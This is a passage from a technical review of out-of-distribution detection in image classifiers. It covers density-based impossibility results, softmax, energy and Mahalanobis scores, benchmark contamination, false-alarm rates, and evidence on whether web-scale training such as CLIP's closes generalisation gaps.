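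The OOD data score higher because they cluster around zero, where the training density peaks. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a detector that ranks inputs by their density has an AUROC of about 0.06, far worse than chance. Reversing the ranking would give 0.94. But if the OOD data came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, the original ranking would give 0.94 and the reversed one 0.06. The training density is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which ranking to use.

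In high dimensions, the region with the highest density can contain almost no samples. For a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, yet practically every sample lies about 55 units away. Zhang and Wischik accept using low density to find outliers, meaning unlikely draws from the training distribution, but not to find draws from another distribution.

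Density also depends on the scale used to record the data, which is the basis of Le Lan and Dinh's argument in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020). Suppose each image has a brightness $b$ between 0 and 1, with density $2b$. A bright image at $b = 0.9$ then has nine times the density of a dark one at $b = 0.1$. If we record $b^2$ instead, every image has the same density. If we record $b^3$, the density becomes $2/(3b)$, and the dark image has nine times the density of the bright one. Changing the scale does not change the images or the probability of any set of them. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that using density to detect anomalies relies on strong, usually unstated assumptions.

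The ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ avoids this problem, since a change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor. It is also the best possible score. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, no other test catches more OOD inputs at the same rate of false alarms. The catch is that nobody has $p_{\text{out}}$. Zhang and Wischik argue that many detectors amount to a likelihood ratio with some stand-in for it:

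- Ranking by density alone assumes that $p_{\text{out}}$ is constant. But a density that is constant in $b$ is not constant in $b^3$, and this is where the choice of units comes in.
- Some methods train a second model on a large collection of miscellaneous images and use its density.
- Another method measures how many bits, $L(x)$, a standard compression program needs for the image, and in effect takes $p_{\text{out}}(x) \propto 2^{-L(x)}$. Simple images then count as more likely to be OOD.
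- A detector that rejects inputs when the classifier's answer is uncertain in effect takes $p_{\text{out}}(x) \propto e^{H(x)}\, p_{\text{in}}(x)$, where $H$ is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities. This describes OOD inputs as ID inputs with extra weight on the ambiguous ones.

Each of these is a guess about what the world contains beyond the training data. A detector may work well where the guess it relies on is accurate, and listing the guesses at least makes them explicit.

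This seems to conflict with the success of Garov and Chaudhuri's density-based learner, but the two results make different assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri assume that the training and OOD distributions have disjoint supports, so the training density is zero at every OOD input. No smooth, reversible change of units can make a zero density positive, so an exact density model would distinguish OOD inputs from training inputs. But a normal distribution has positive density everywhere, as do many models that people fit to images. *GradPCA* also argues for defining OOD inputs by support rather than by relative likelihood, partly because this better fits the practical aim of finding inputs on which the model is likely to fail.

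### Do real data meet the assumptions?

A few of the assumptions are easy to check. For example, images have bounded support because pixel values have a fixed range. But the most important assumptions concern OOD inputs, and ID samples provide no information about those. Ten thousand photographs of German signs can't show whether the gap between familiar and unfamiliar signs is wide or doesn't exist. Researchers can measure the distance between two existing datasets, but the result may not apply to the inputs a car encounters later.

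Practical detectors often do reasonably well on benchmarks. This is compatible with the impossibility theorems, because those theorems concern the worst domain in $\mathcal{D}$, while a benchmark tests a few domains that somebody picked. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that the usual benchmarks have helpful properties, such as well-separated supports, and suggest that a theory of average rather than worst cases might explain more. They admit that their results generally fall short of explaining why practical methods succeed. Similarly, the theorems of Fang and colleagues support detection when ID and OOD images clearly differ in both content and style. Near-OOD data may overlap with the training data, and they call the feasibility of detecting it an open question. They advise against expecting any algorithm to work everywhere.

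A detector in use also receives unlabelled inputs, which the learners above do not have. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a batch of these could help, for instance in estimating $\alpha$. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit on this approach for detectors that adjust their own thresholds. Suppose a car's familiarity scores fall over a week. If the cause is fog, the detector should lower its threshold to keep accepting familiar signs, but if the car has reached a region with unfamiliar signs, a lower threshold would let them through. Both causes can produce the same stream of scores, so without labels, someone has to look at the pictures to tell which it is.

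## Controlled experiments on detectors

The impossibility theorems concern worst cases, so only experiments can show how well a detector does on particular OOD images. For large experiments, researchers usually use ImageNet-1K as the ID data. It has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Three scores

Most detectors add a score to a classifier that engineers have already trained to tell the ID classes apart. The simplest, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016 as a baseline, is the maximum softmax probability, the largest of the values $p_k$ that softmax gives the $K$ classes:

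$$s_{\text{softmax}}(x) = \max_k p_k.$$

If the classifier gives one sign 40% and another 35%, the score is 0.40, and the image may well show neither.

The energy score, which Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, works from the outputs $z_j$ that go into softmax, but keeps their overall size:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

Softmax depends only on the gaps between outputs, so outputs of 10, 2 and 1 give the same largest softmax value, 0.9995, as outputs of 4, −4 and −5. Their energy scores differ, at about 10 and 4. Unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker outputs, and the energy score can reflect this even when the softmax score doesn't.

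The Mahalanobis score, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), uses the features $e(x)$ that the network computes just before its outputs. Let $\mu_c$ be the average features of class $c$ in the training data, and let the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describe how the features vary around those averages. Then

$$s_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x) = -\min_c \,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c).$$

This is the squared distance to the nearest class average, negated so that a higher score still means a more familiar image. The $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each deviation by the usual variation in that direction. Suppose two independent features have variances of 100 and 1. An image 10 units from the nearest average along the first has a squared distance of 1, while an image 3 units away along the second has a squared distance of 9 and counts as much less familiar.

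### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that scores of this kind measure the wrong thing. The softmax score reflects how strongly the classifier favours one known class over the others, the energy score reflects how strongly it responds overall, and the Mahalanobis score reflects how unusual the features are. None of these is the probability that the input came from another distribution, and training on known classes does not require a network to learn what would separate them from unknown ones.

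In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) reached 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Most of what distinguishes a cat from an airplane or a truck also applies to a dog, so the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

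Li and colleagues measured how much of a detector's error comes from the features themselves by training an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of images labelled as ID or OOD. Real detectors don't have these OOD labels, so the researchers treat the oracle's error on new images, measured as one minus AUROC, as irreducible. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet-1K against three OOD sets: ImageNet-OOD (objects outside the 1,000 classes), Textures (patterned surfaces) and iNaturalist (mostly plants). Even the oracle made many mistakes on the harder sets.

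"Irreducible" is a little too strong, because a Mahalanobis detector draws curved boundaries, which a linear oracle can't, and earlier layers of a network may contain information that the last layer has lost. The oracle is still a reasonable guide to what detectors can achieve with the usual features.

The other part of the error comes from irrelevant features. A Mahalanobis score includes every direction in which features vary, though only some help separate a given OOD set. When the researchers used the OOD images to choose the most useful directions, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, this closed nearly all the gap to the oracle. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so an engineer can't choose the directions in advance without knowing what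 the OOD inputs will be.

Softmax scores can fail because a familiar image is ambiguous. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, and all three are correct labels. When Li and colleagues used only ImageNet photographs with several correct labels as the ID data, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Unfamiliar images can also produce confident answers, and on the "striped" class in Textures, the output-based scores did no better than chance.

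Over 14 models and the three OOD sets, the softmax score's FPR@95 averaged 66.5%, so it accepted about two thirds of the OOD images. The paper also reports averages above 60% for the energy score and two similar scores. The problem occurs with text too. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 96.3% accurate on ID text, but all four scores accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions as ID.

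### Attempted remedies

One response is to show the classifier some OOD data in training. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, the network learns the ID classes as usual but also learns to be undecided about a collection of other images. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x), y) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D_{\text{train-out}}}\,\ell(f(x'), u),$$

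where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $D_{\text{train-out}}$ is the collection of outliers, and $u$ gives every class the same probability. For 43 traffic signs that would be about 2.3% each. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers matter.

Outlier exposure often works. In the OpenOOD experiments of Zhang and colleagues, it raised the near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.880 for the softmax baseline to 0.948, and lowered classification accuracy only from 95.1% to 94.6%. On CIFAR-100 it raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.803 to 0.883, but several methods without outliers did better on far-OOD images. Their explanation is that the training outliers resembled one of the near-OOD test sets.

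Li and colleagues found a larger drawback when they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and tested the classifier under covariate shift. They used photographs of the same classes from two other collections and images with 15 kinds of corruption, including snow, fog and blur. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these images by over 10%. This loss would outweigh the benefit for the traffic-sign classifier, which should still recognize signs in fog. Outlier exposure also didn't improve detection of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers.

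Adding an extra class for "something else" has the difficulty Scheirer and colleagues foresaw. Li's team trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer in meaning to the in-distribution classes.

Other researchers have tried to measure a model's uncertainty about its own parameters, for instance by training several networks and comparing their answers. This uncertainty shrinks as in-distribution data is added, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. In a test with airplanes, dogs and trucks as the in-distribution classes, detection got worse as the number of training images grew.

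A detector can also use a generative model instead of a classifier. Such a model learns the distribution of the images themselves, and the density it assigns to an image, usually called the image's likelihood, can serve as a score. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues reported that several types of model trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 unexpectedly gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

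This seems to happen partly because these models learn correlations between nearby pixels more than the content of an image. Newer models still have this problem. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet-1K, and found that it did fairly well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. When they added noise to the texture images, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on them.

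They also fitted a simple density model to a ResNet-50's features and deliberately made it worse in steps. With each step, the model described the ID data less well but separated them better from ImageNet-OOD. This fits the theoretical argument that even an exact training density isn't enough for OOD detection.

### Where detectors do well

All this sounds bleak, but detectors separate many kinds of image quite well. These are some of Zhang and colleagues' results for ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50:

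| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| ASH, on a network trained with AugMix | 0.822 | 0.961 |

ASH adjusts the features before computing a score like energy, and AugMix trains the network on mixtures of distorted copies of each image. The highest near-OOD figure in the study was 0.822, but no method was best in every setting. On CIFAR-10, ASH scored 0.753 for near-OOD, against 0.880 for softmax, and its performance fell considerably on transformers.

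Stronger networks have since produced better results. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large vision transformer. The best FPR@95 was 1.2% on iNaturalist plants, 5.8% on OpenImage-O, a varied set, and 16.9% on NINCO, a hand-checked set of harder images. These figures are optimistic because the best detector was chosen separately for each OOD set, while somebody deploying a detector has to choose one beforehand.

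Pretraining accounts for much of the improvement. Zhang's team compared networks of the same size and found that one pretrained with DINOv2, a method for learning from unlabelled images, beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier in every OOD test. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining helps. On ImageNet-OOD, the softmax score's FPR@95 fell from 83.2% with a ResNet-18 to 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 model. But they found that the irreducible error falls very slowly with scale and was still over 5% for that model.

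They also noticed a sudden jump in performance for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was taken. Those models had already trained on the "unknown" classes. EVA02-L is one of them, so its best FPR@95 of 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD may be partly due to this overlap. Engineers can reasonably use such pretraining, but the result is weak evidence of how well a model detects objects that were missing from its pretraining data too.

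The two sides disagree more about what to expect of a detector than about the numbers. If a factory's only unfamiliar images come from broken cameras or the wrong product, a detector that handles far-OOD images may be all it needs. Li's team want a method that estimates the probability that an input comes from another distribution, and a good score on a few OOD sets doesn't show that a detector can do this.

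### Choosing the test images

A benchmark result depends heavily on who chose the OOD images and how. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) point out in *In or Out?* that nobody can draw a random sample from everything that might turn up in use. Even the near and far labels partly reflect the results. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets by how difficult they were for detectors, so detectors should be expected to do better on the far ones.

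Test images labelled OOD must also actually be OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues counted an image as OOD only if it contained no object from any ImageNet-1K class, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets and found known objects in many of them. Some sets included whole classes that belonged to ImageNet, such as hayfields, although "hay" is an ImageNet-1K class. In other cases the known object was incidental, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky or a zebra used as an example of "striped".

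These mistakes penalise good classifiers. One test image showed an empty desert road with a pole at the side. A vision transformer correctly recognised the pole with high confidence, but the benchmark counted this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing and was credited with detecting an OOD image.

Suppose an ideal detector rejects every image without a known object and accepts 95% of those with one. Its FPR@95 on a contaminated set would be 95% of the contaminated share. The table compares that with the lowest figures Rozumnyi and colleagues obtained with EVA02-L on the full sets:

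| OOD set | Images with a known object | FPR@95 of the ideal detector | Lowest measured FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 25.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% | 40.2% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 50.7% | 30.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 33.1% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

A sample of 400 has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the small differences are within sampling error. But on Places, the winning detector had a far lower FPR@95 than the ideal one, which is possible only if it rejected more than half of the images that contain a known object. On a set like this, a lower FPR@95 can indicate a worse detector. SSB-hard is also one of the two near-OOD sets in OpenOOD, which makes the 0.822 hard to interpret.

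Bitterwolf and his co-authors built a clean test set, NINCO, by checking 5,879 images in 64 classes one at a time. Many detectors did not consistently outperform the softmax score on these images. The researchers also made simple synthetic images to imitate problems such as camera failure. A surprising number of detectors missed these, especially detectors that did well on natural photographs.

A clean set can still differ from the ID data in style, because its photographs come from another source. A detector may then respond to the style and appear to have recognised a new class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to remove this difference by taking all their images from ImageNet-21K, which has the same origin as ImageNet-1K. They excluded any class above or below a known class in the WordNet hierarchy. They also excluded all living things, because their categories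 overlap too much ("herbivore" includes cattle). They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by eye and six hours on a final review, which removed pairs such as violin and viola that people can hardly tell apart in a photograph. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

One experiment compared the new classes in ImageNet-OOD with drawings, paintings and other renditions of known classes, matching the two groups by how far the images were from their nearest ImageNet-1K neighbours. At similar distances, newer detectors reacted more strongly to the change of style than to the new classes. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but greatly lowered the scores from two detectors. On ImageNet-OOD, newer detectors performed only slightly better than softmax.

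When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled images of known classes to the in-distribution test set in OpenOOD, most detectors lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC. The AUROC of the softmax score fell from 0.760 to 0.608. A car with such a detector would probably reject familiar road signs as out-of-distribution in bad weather.

The newer detectors do no better than the softmax score at catching the classifier's mistakes, the aim Guérin and colleagues propose. Yang and colleagues cite four studies that all found this, and their own experiments, with nine detectors on 13 types of network, suggest why. A new-class benchmark counts a detector as correct when it accepts any image of a known class, even one the classifier gets wrong, whereas a test of failure detection counts accepting a misclassified image as a mistake. Most of the newer detectors' gains on earlier benchmarks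 came from accepting more of these misclassified images, not from rejecting more images of new classes.

### OOD images hidden in ImageNet

Another way to find OOD images that match the ID data in style is to look for labelling errors in that data. Annotators recently rechecked all 50,000 images in ImageNet-1K's validation set and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two people examine each of these images using a description from the language model GPT-5.4, a reverse image search, the original label and pictures from similar classes. A third person joined them to settle disagreements.

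They found that 962 of the images showed a known class, and they could not agree on a label for another 980. The remaining 655 showed something identifiable that was not among the 1,000 classes, and these became Fi-ImageNet-1k. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, but ImageNet labels it as an electric ray.

Detectors do badly on this set. Among eight supervised models, each with the best of the 21 detectors, FPR@95 ranged from 64.4% to 80.2%, with a sampling margin of less than four points. But the set is skewed toward hard cases, because the people who checked ImageNet missed all of these images, so an average unfamiliar object is probably easier to detect.

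The paper also tests vision-language models, which learn to match images with text and can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes. A method called NegLabel adds names of things outside those classes. If $t_c$ are the known names and $\hat{t}_m$ the added ones, its score is

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c a(x, t_c)}{\sum_c a(x, t_c) + \sum_m a(x, \hat{t}_m)}, \qquad a(x,t) = e^{\text{sim}(x,t)/0.01},$$

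where $\text{sim}(x,t)$ is the similarity between image and text. Suppose a photograph of a kangaroo sign has a similarity of 0.32 to "kangaroo warning" and 0.30 to "priority road", and there are no other names. The score is then $1/(1+e^2)$, or about 0.12, and the detector would probably reject the image.

The choice of added names makes an enormous difference:

| Added names | Mean FPR@95 over eight models |
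|---|---|
| None (best of seven other scores) | 77.8% |
| General dictionary words, far from the known classes | 74.6% |
| Close relatives of each known class, suggested by a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the OOD objects | 13.8% |

With the correct names, the best model's FPR@95 was 6.0%, but without them no result was below 51%. So these models contain the information needed to recognise most of the images as unfamiliar, but they lack a list of what to look for. Asking a language model for close relatives can help extend the list, and it might suggest a 90 sign to someone who had only 80 and 100. But it can't cover things that nobody has thought of, which will turn up under the open-world assumption.

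### Red ink and black ink

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that an OOD image can be easier to detect when it looks more like the training data, contrary to the usual assumption. They trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts, and treated photographs with ink or a colour chart as OOD. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, even though red ink looks more like the brownish-red lesions.

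The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. Across 40 detectors, 3,795 settings and seven benchmarks, most detectors did worse when the unfamiliar object differed in colour from what the classifier had learned to examine. On the skin photographs, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for detectors based on features and 1.5 for those based on the classifier's confidence.

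Red and black marks might also differ in other ways, such as their size or position. To check this, the researchers changed only the colour of the charts in the photographs, and most detectors still did worse on the dissimilar colours. They also tested a Mahalanobis detector on chest X-rays, on which an enlarged heart appears as a bright area. After training on normal X-rays, the detector found small bright squares more easily than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained it, it found the dark squares more easily.

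They explain this with the formula for the Mahalanobis score, in which $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives little weight to directions where the training features vary a lot. Differences in colour tended to lie along those directions. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour reduced the gap for several detectors. Training with random colour changes was less reliable, and the heavy version reduced accuracy by 5.5 points.

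The missed images matter because purple ink lowered the lesion classifier's accuracy by about 20 points and black ink by 9. The study is limited because it reports the best setting for each detector, leaves out vision-language models, and uses only 34 OOD images for its two industrial benchmarks. But it gives a reason to doubt that near-OOD and far-OOD form a single scale of difficulty, since how hard an input is to detect also depends on which features the classifier learned to use.

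### How many alarms are real

When OOD inputs are rare, most alarms are false, as in the traffic-sign calculation earlier. In general, if $\alpha$ is the share of inputs that are OOD, $t$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of ID inputs that it flags by mistake, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\alpha t}{\alpha t + (1-\alpha) f}.$$

The earlier detector caught 60% of OOD inputs. Suppose another catches only 40%, which corresponds to an FPR@95 of 60% and is still slightly better than the softmax average in Li's experiments. If one input in 1,000 is again OOD and the detector flags 5% of ID inputs, the result is

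$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.4}{0.001 \times 0.4 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.0079,$$

so fewer than 1% of alarms are real. A car that passed 200 signs an hour would raise about ten false alarms an hour and one real alarm every twelve and a half hours. A driver would soon ignore it.

A better detector hardly helps if its threshold still flags 5% of ID inputs. Even if it caught every OOD input, only 2% of its alarms would be real, because nearly all of them would still come from ID inputs. For half its alarms to be real while it catches 40% of OOD inputs, it could flag only about one ID input in 2,500. FPR@95 doesn't measure whether a detector can do that, because it fixes the false alarm rate at one in 20.

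How much false alarms matter depends on what the car does after an alarm. If it only saves the image for somebody to label later, about one saved image in 126 will be OOD, nearly eight times the one in 1,000 it would get by saving images at random. If it stops at every alarm, the detector is useless, because about 125 of every 126 stops will be false alarms.

The share of OOD inputs also varies. Fi-ImageNet-1k makes up 1.3% of ImageNet's validation set. At that rate, with the 65.0% FPR@95 that Rozumnyi and colleagues measured for EVA02-L, about one alarm in 12 would be real. If a car crosses a border and one sign in five is unfamiliar, about two in three alarms from a detector that catches 40% of unfamiliar signs would be real. The share of signs it flags would also rise from 5% to 12%, which would be noticeable within a few hundred signs, although thick fog could produce the same rise.

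## Tests of whether more training data closes the gap

Detectors would matter less if training sets were broad enough that few inputs were unfamiliar. Many of the classifiers in the experiments above learned from about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, but developers now train image models on billions of pictures from the web. Researchers disagree about how much this reduces the problem.

### Two views of scale

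On the coverage view, a large enough corpus makes nearly all inputs in-distribution and leaves too few new ones to matter much. The car that filmed the German benchmark couldn't record signs at night, but the web has plenty of pictures of signs at night, in snow and in Australia, so a web crawl has far fewer structural gaps than a planned collection. The crawl may not need every combination of conditions either, if a model that has seen snow and stop signs separately can recognise a snowy stop sign.

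On the moving-boundary view, more training data widens the range of familiar inputs but always leaves some outside it. Web data has a long tail of rare cases, and if that tail follows a power law, each further cut in the probability of meeting an unseen case requires a multiple of the data already collected. Many conditions never appear on the web, and others don't exist yet when the data is crawled. People also give better models harder tasks, which bring new unfamiliar inputs.

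Under both views, a bigger corpus will raise scores on most existing tests, so a higher score alone doesn't favor either one. Researchers learn more from checking what the training data contained and testing what happens when they remove part of it.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

New images from the same source as a model's training data should be easy for it to classify. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt ImageNet's test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. To build the new set of 10,000 images, they took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed each class.

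| Model | Accuracy on the original images | Accuracy on the new images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet, the best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across the models, far more than the sampling error of about one point. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, it fell by 3 to 15 points.

One suspect was a decade of tuning models against the same test images. If that were the cause, the later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. In fact they gained slightly more:

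$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.11 \times \text{accuracy}_{\text{original}} - 20.2\%.$$

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. To test this, they made three versions of the new set, which differed in how many workers had picked each image as an example of its class.

| Version | Average share of workers who picked an image | Average change in accuracy |
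|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most-picked images | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet average accuracy varies by about 14 points.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was biased. With only about ten workers per image, the measured share of workers who pick an image is noisy. An image that 60% of all workers would pick has a 17% chance of getting at least eight votes out of ten. If the pool of candidates contains many such images, some will seem to be clearer examples than they are, and the new test set will be harder than the old one. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the shares again and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points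 of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

So the rebuilt test set is weaker evidence of a failure to generalise than it first appeared. It better illustrates how hard it is to sample the same distribution twice, even when trying to.

The straight line turned out to be useful in its own right. Recht and colleagues sketch how it could arise. Suppose image difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a model of skill $s$ classifies an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model's accuracy is then

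$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Every model lies on one straight line when its accuracies on two test sets are transformed by $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and plotted against each other. Later researchers drew such lines for classifiers trained on ImageNet and asked whether a new model was more accurate on shifted images than its accuracy on the standard test set would predict. They call the difference between its actual and predicted accuracy its effective robustness.

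WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, uses larger shifts of kinds that occur in practice. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes several of its datasets, including one for finding heads of wheat in photographs from different countries and another for recognising toxic comments when toxicity is correlated with the demographic groups mentioned. Koh and colleagues found that models trained in the standard way performed substantially worse outside the training distribution, and that existing methods for handling shifts didn't close the gap. Newer models' results on the same data are harder to interpret because, as Yu and colleagues warn, pretraining may have leaked information about the test.

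### Was CLIP trained on the answers?

The best early evidence for the coverage view came from CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels. It also lost much less accuracy on drawings and other unusual images than classifiers trained on ImageNet did. But the web contains many drawings, so the drawings in these tests may not have been OOD for CLIP.

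In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed training images to test whether CLIP generalizes well mainly because its training data resembles the test data. They used LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of the ImageNet classes. About 3.1% of the sketches had near-duplicates in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had duplicates, but only 35% of those with no close match.

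A causal test gave a more favorable result for CLIP. For each sketch, the researchers deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest image in ImageNet's training set. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images and left a training set no closer to the sketches than ImageNet is. When they retrained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images, its accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches.

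But deleting the closest matches leaves other drawings in place. A model tested on a sketch of a dog may still have trained on thousands of sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to remove the whole style in a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, ambiguous or "renditions" (drawings, paintings, clip art and the like), and trained filters to sort the rest. They found that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier study's fully pruned dataset were renditions.

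They then trained CLIP on three datasets of about 57 million images each, and tested it on images whose style they had also checked.

| Training data | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| A random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them, and the loss hardly changed as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. If anything, the 17.8% accuracy is probably too high, because the filter's precision was 98% on validation images, which would leave about a million non-natural images in the training set.

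This overturns the more optimistic reading of the 2023 result, and the two papers share several authors. CLIP still generalised a little. Models trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy, so some of what they learned from natural images carried over. On natural images with unusual viewpoints or backgrounds, the model trained only on natural images was as robust as one trained on everything.

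Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) asked whether training on a variety of image styles can make up for a missing one. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, they trained small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of photographs and other styles, then tested them all on sketches of the same held-out classes.

| Added to the photographs in training | Accuracy on sketches |
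|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of other classes in the test's list of answers | 28.1% |
| The same styles, plus sketches of classes not in that list | 36.9% |
| The same styles, plus sketches including the held-out classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles, with no sketches, closed about 43% of the gap between the first row and the last, which supports the coverage view. But more than half the gap remained, and the models failed on Quickdraw, a set of rough doodles, whatever other styles were in their training data.

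The 28.1% is odd because adding sketches made the model slightly worse at classifying sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, assigning any sketch to one of the classes it had seen sketched. Consistent with this, replacing those sketches with sketches of unrelated classes raised accuracy by 8.8 points. Partial coverage of a condition can apparently be worse than none. For example, if a carmaker's night footage included only speed-limit signs, the classifier might learn to label anything dark as a speed-limit sign.

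### How often a concept appears

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how much the number of training examples of a concept affects a model's performance on it. They listed 4,029 concepts from 27 tests, mostly the names of objects, and counted the images in five training sets that showed each concept and had it in the caption. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

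Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count. If $f$ is the number of training examples of a concept, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the test. Suppose $b$ is 8 points. Going from 100 pictures of a sign to 1,000 then gains 8 points, the next 8 points take another 9,000 pictures, and the 8 after that take another 90,000.

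Common concepts might have more near-copies of the test images in the training data. To check, Udandarao and colleagues used a model trained after removing the 50 million of 200 million LAION images that were most similar to the test images. Accuracy fell substantially, but the logarithmic trend remained. The trend also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the training sets. The same concepts tended to be rare in different datasets, so merging several web crawls will help less than one might expect. The researchers built a test set called "Let It Wag!" from 130,000 images of 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Across 40 CLIP models, accuracy on this set was up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, though the gap seemed to narrow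 for the largest models.

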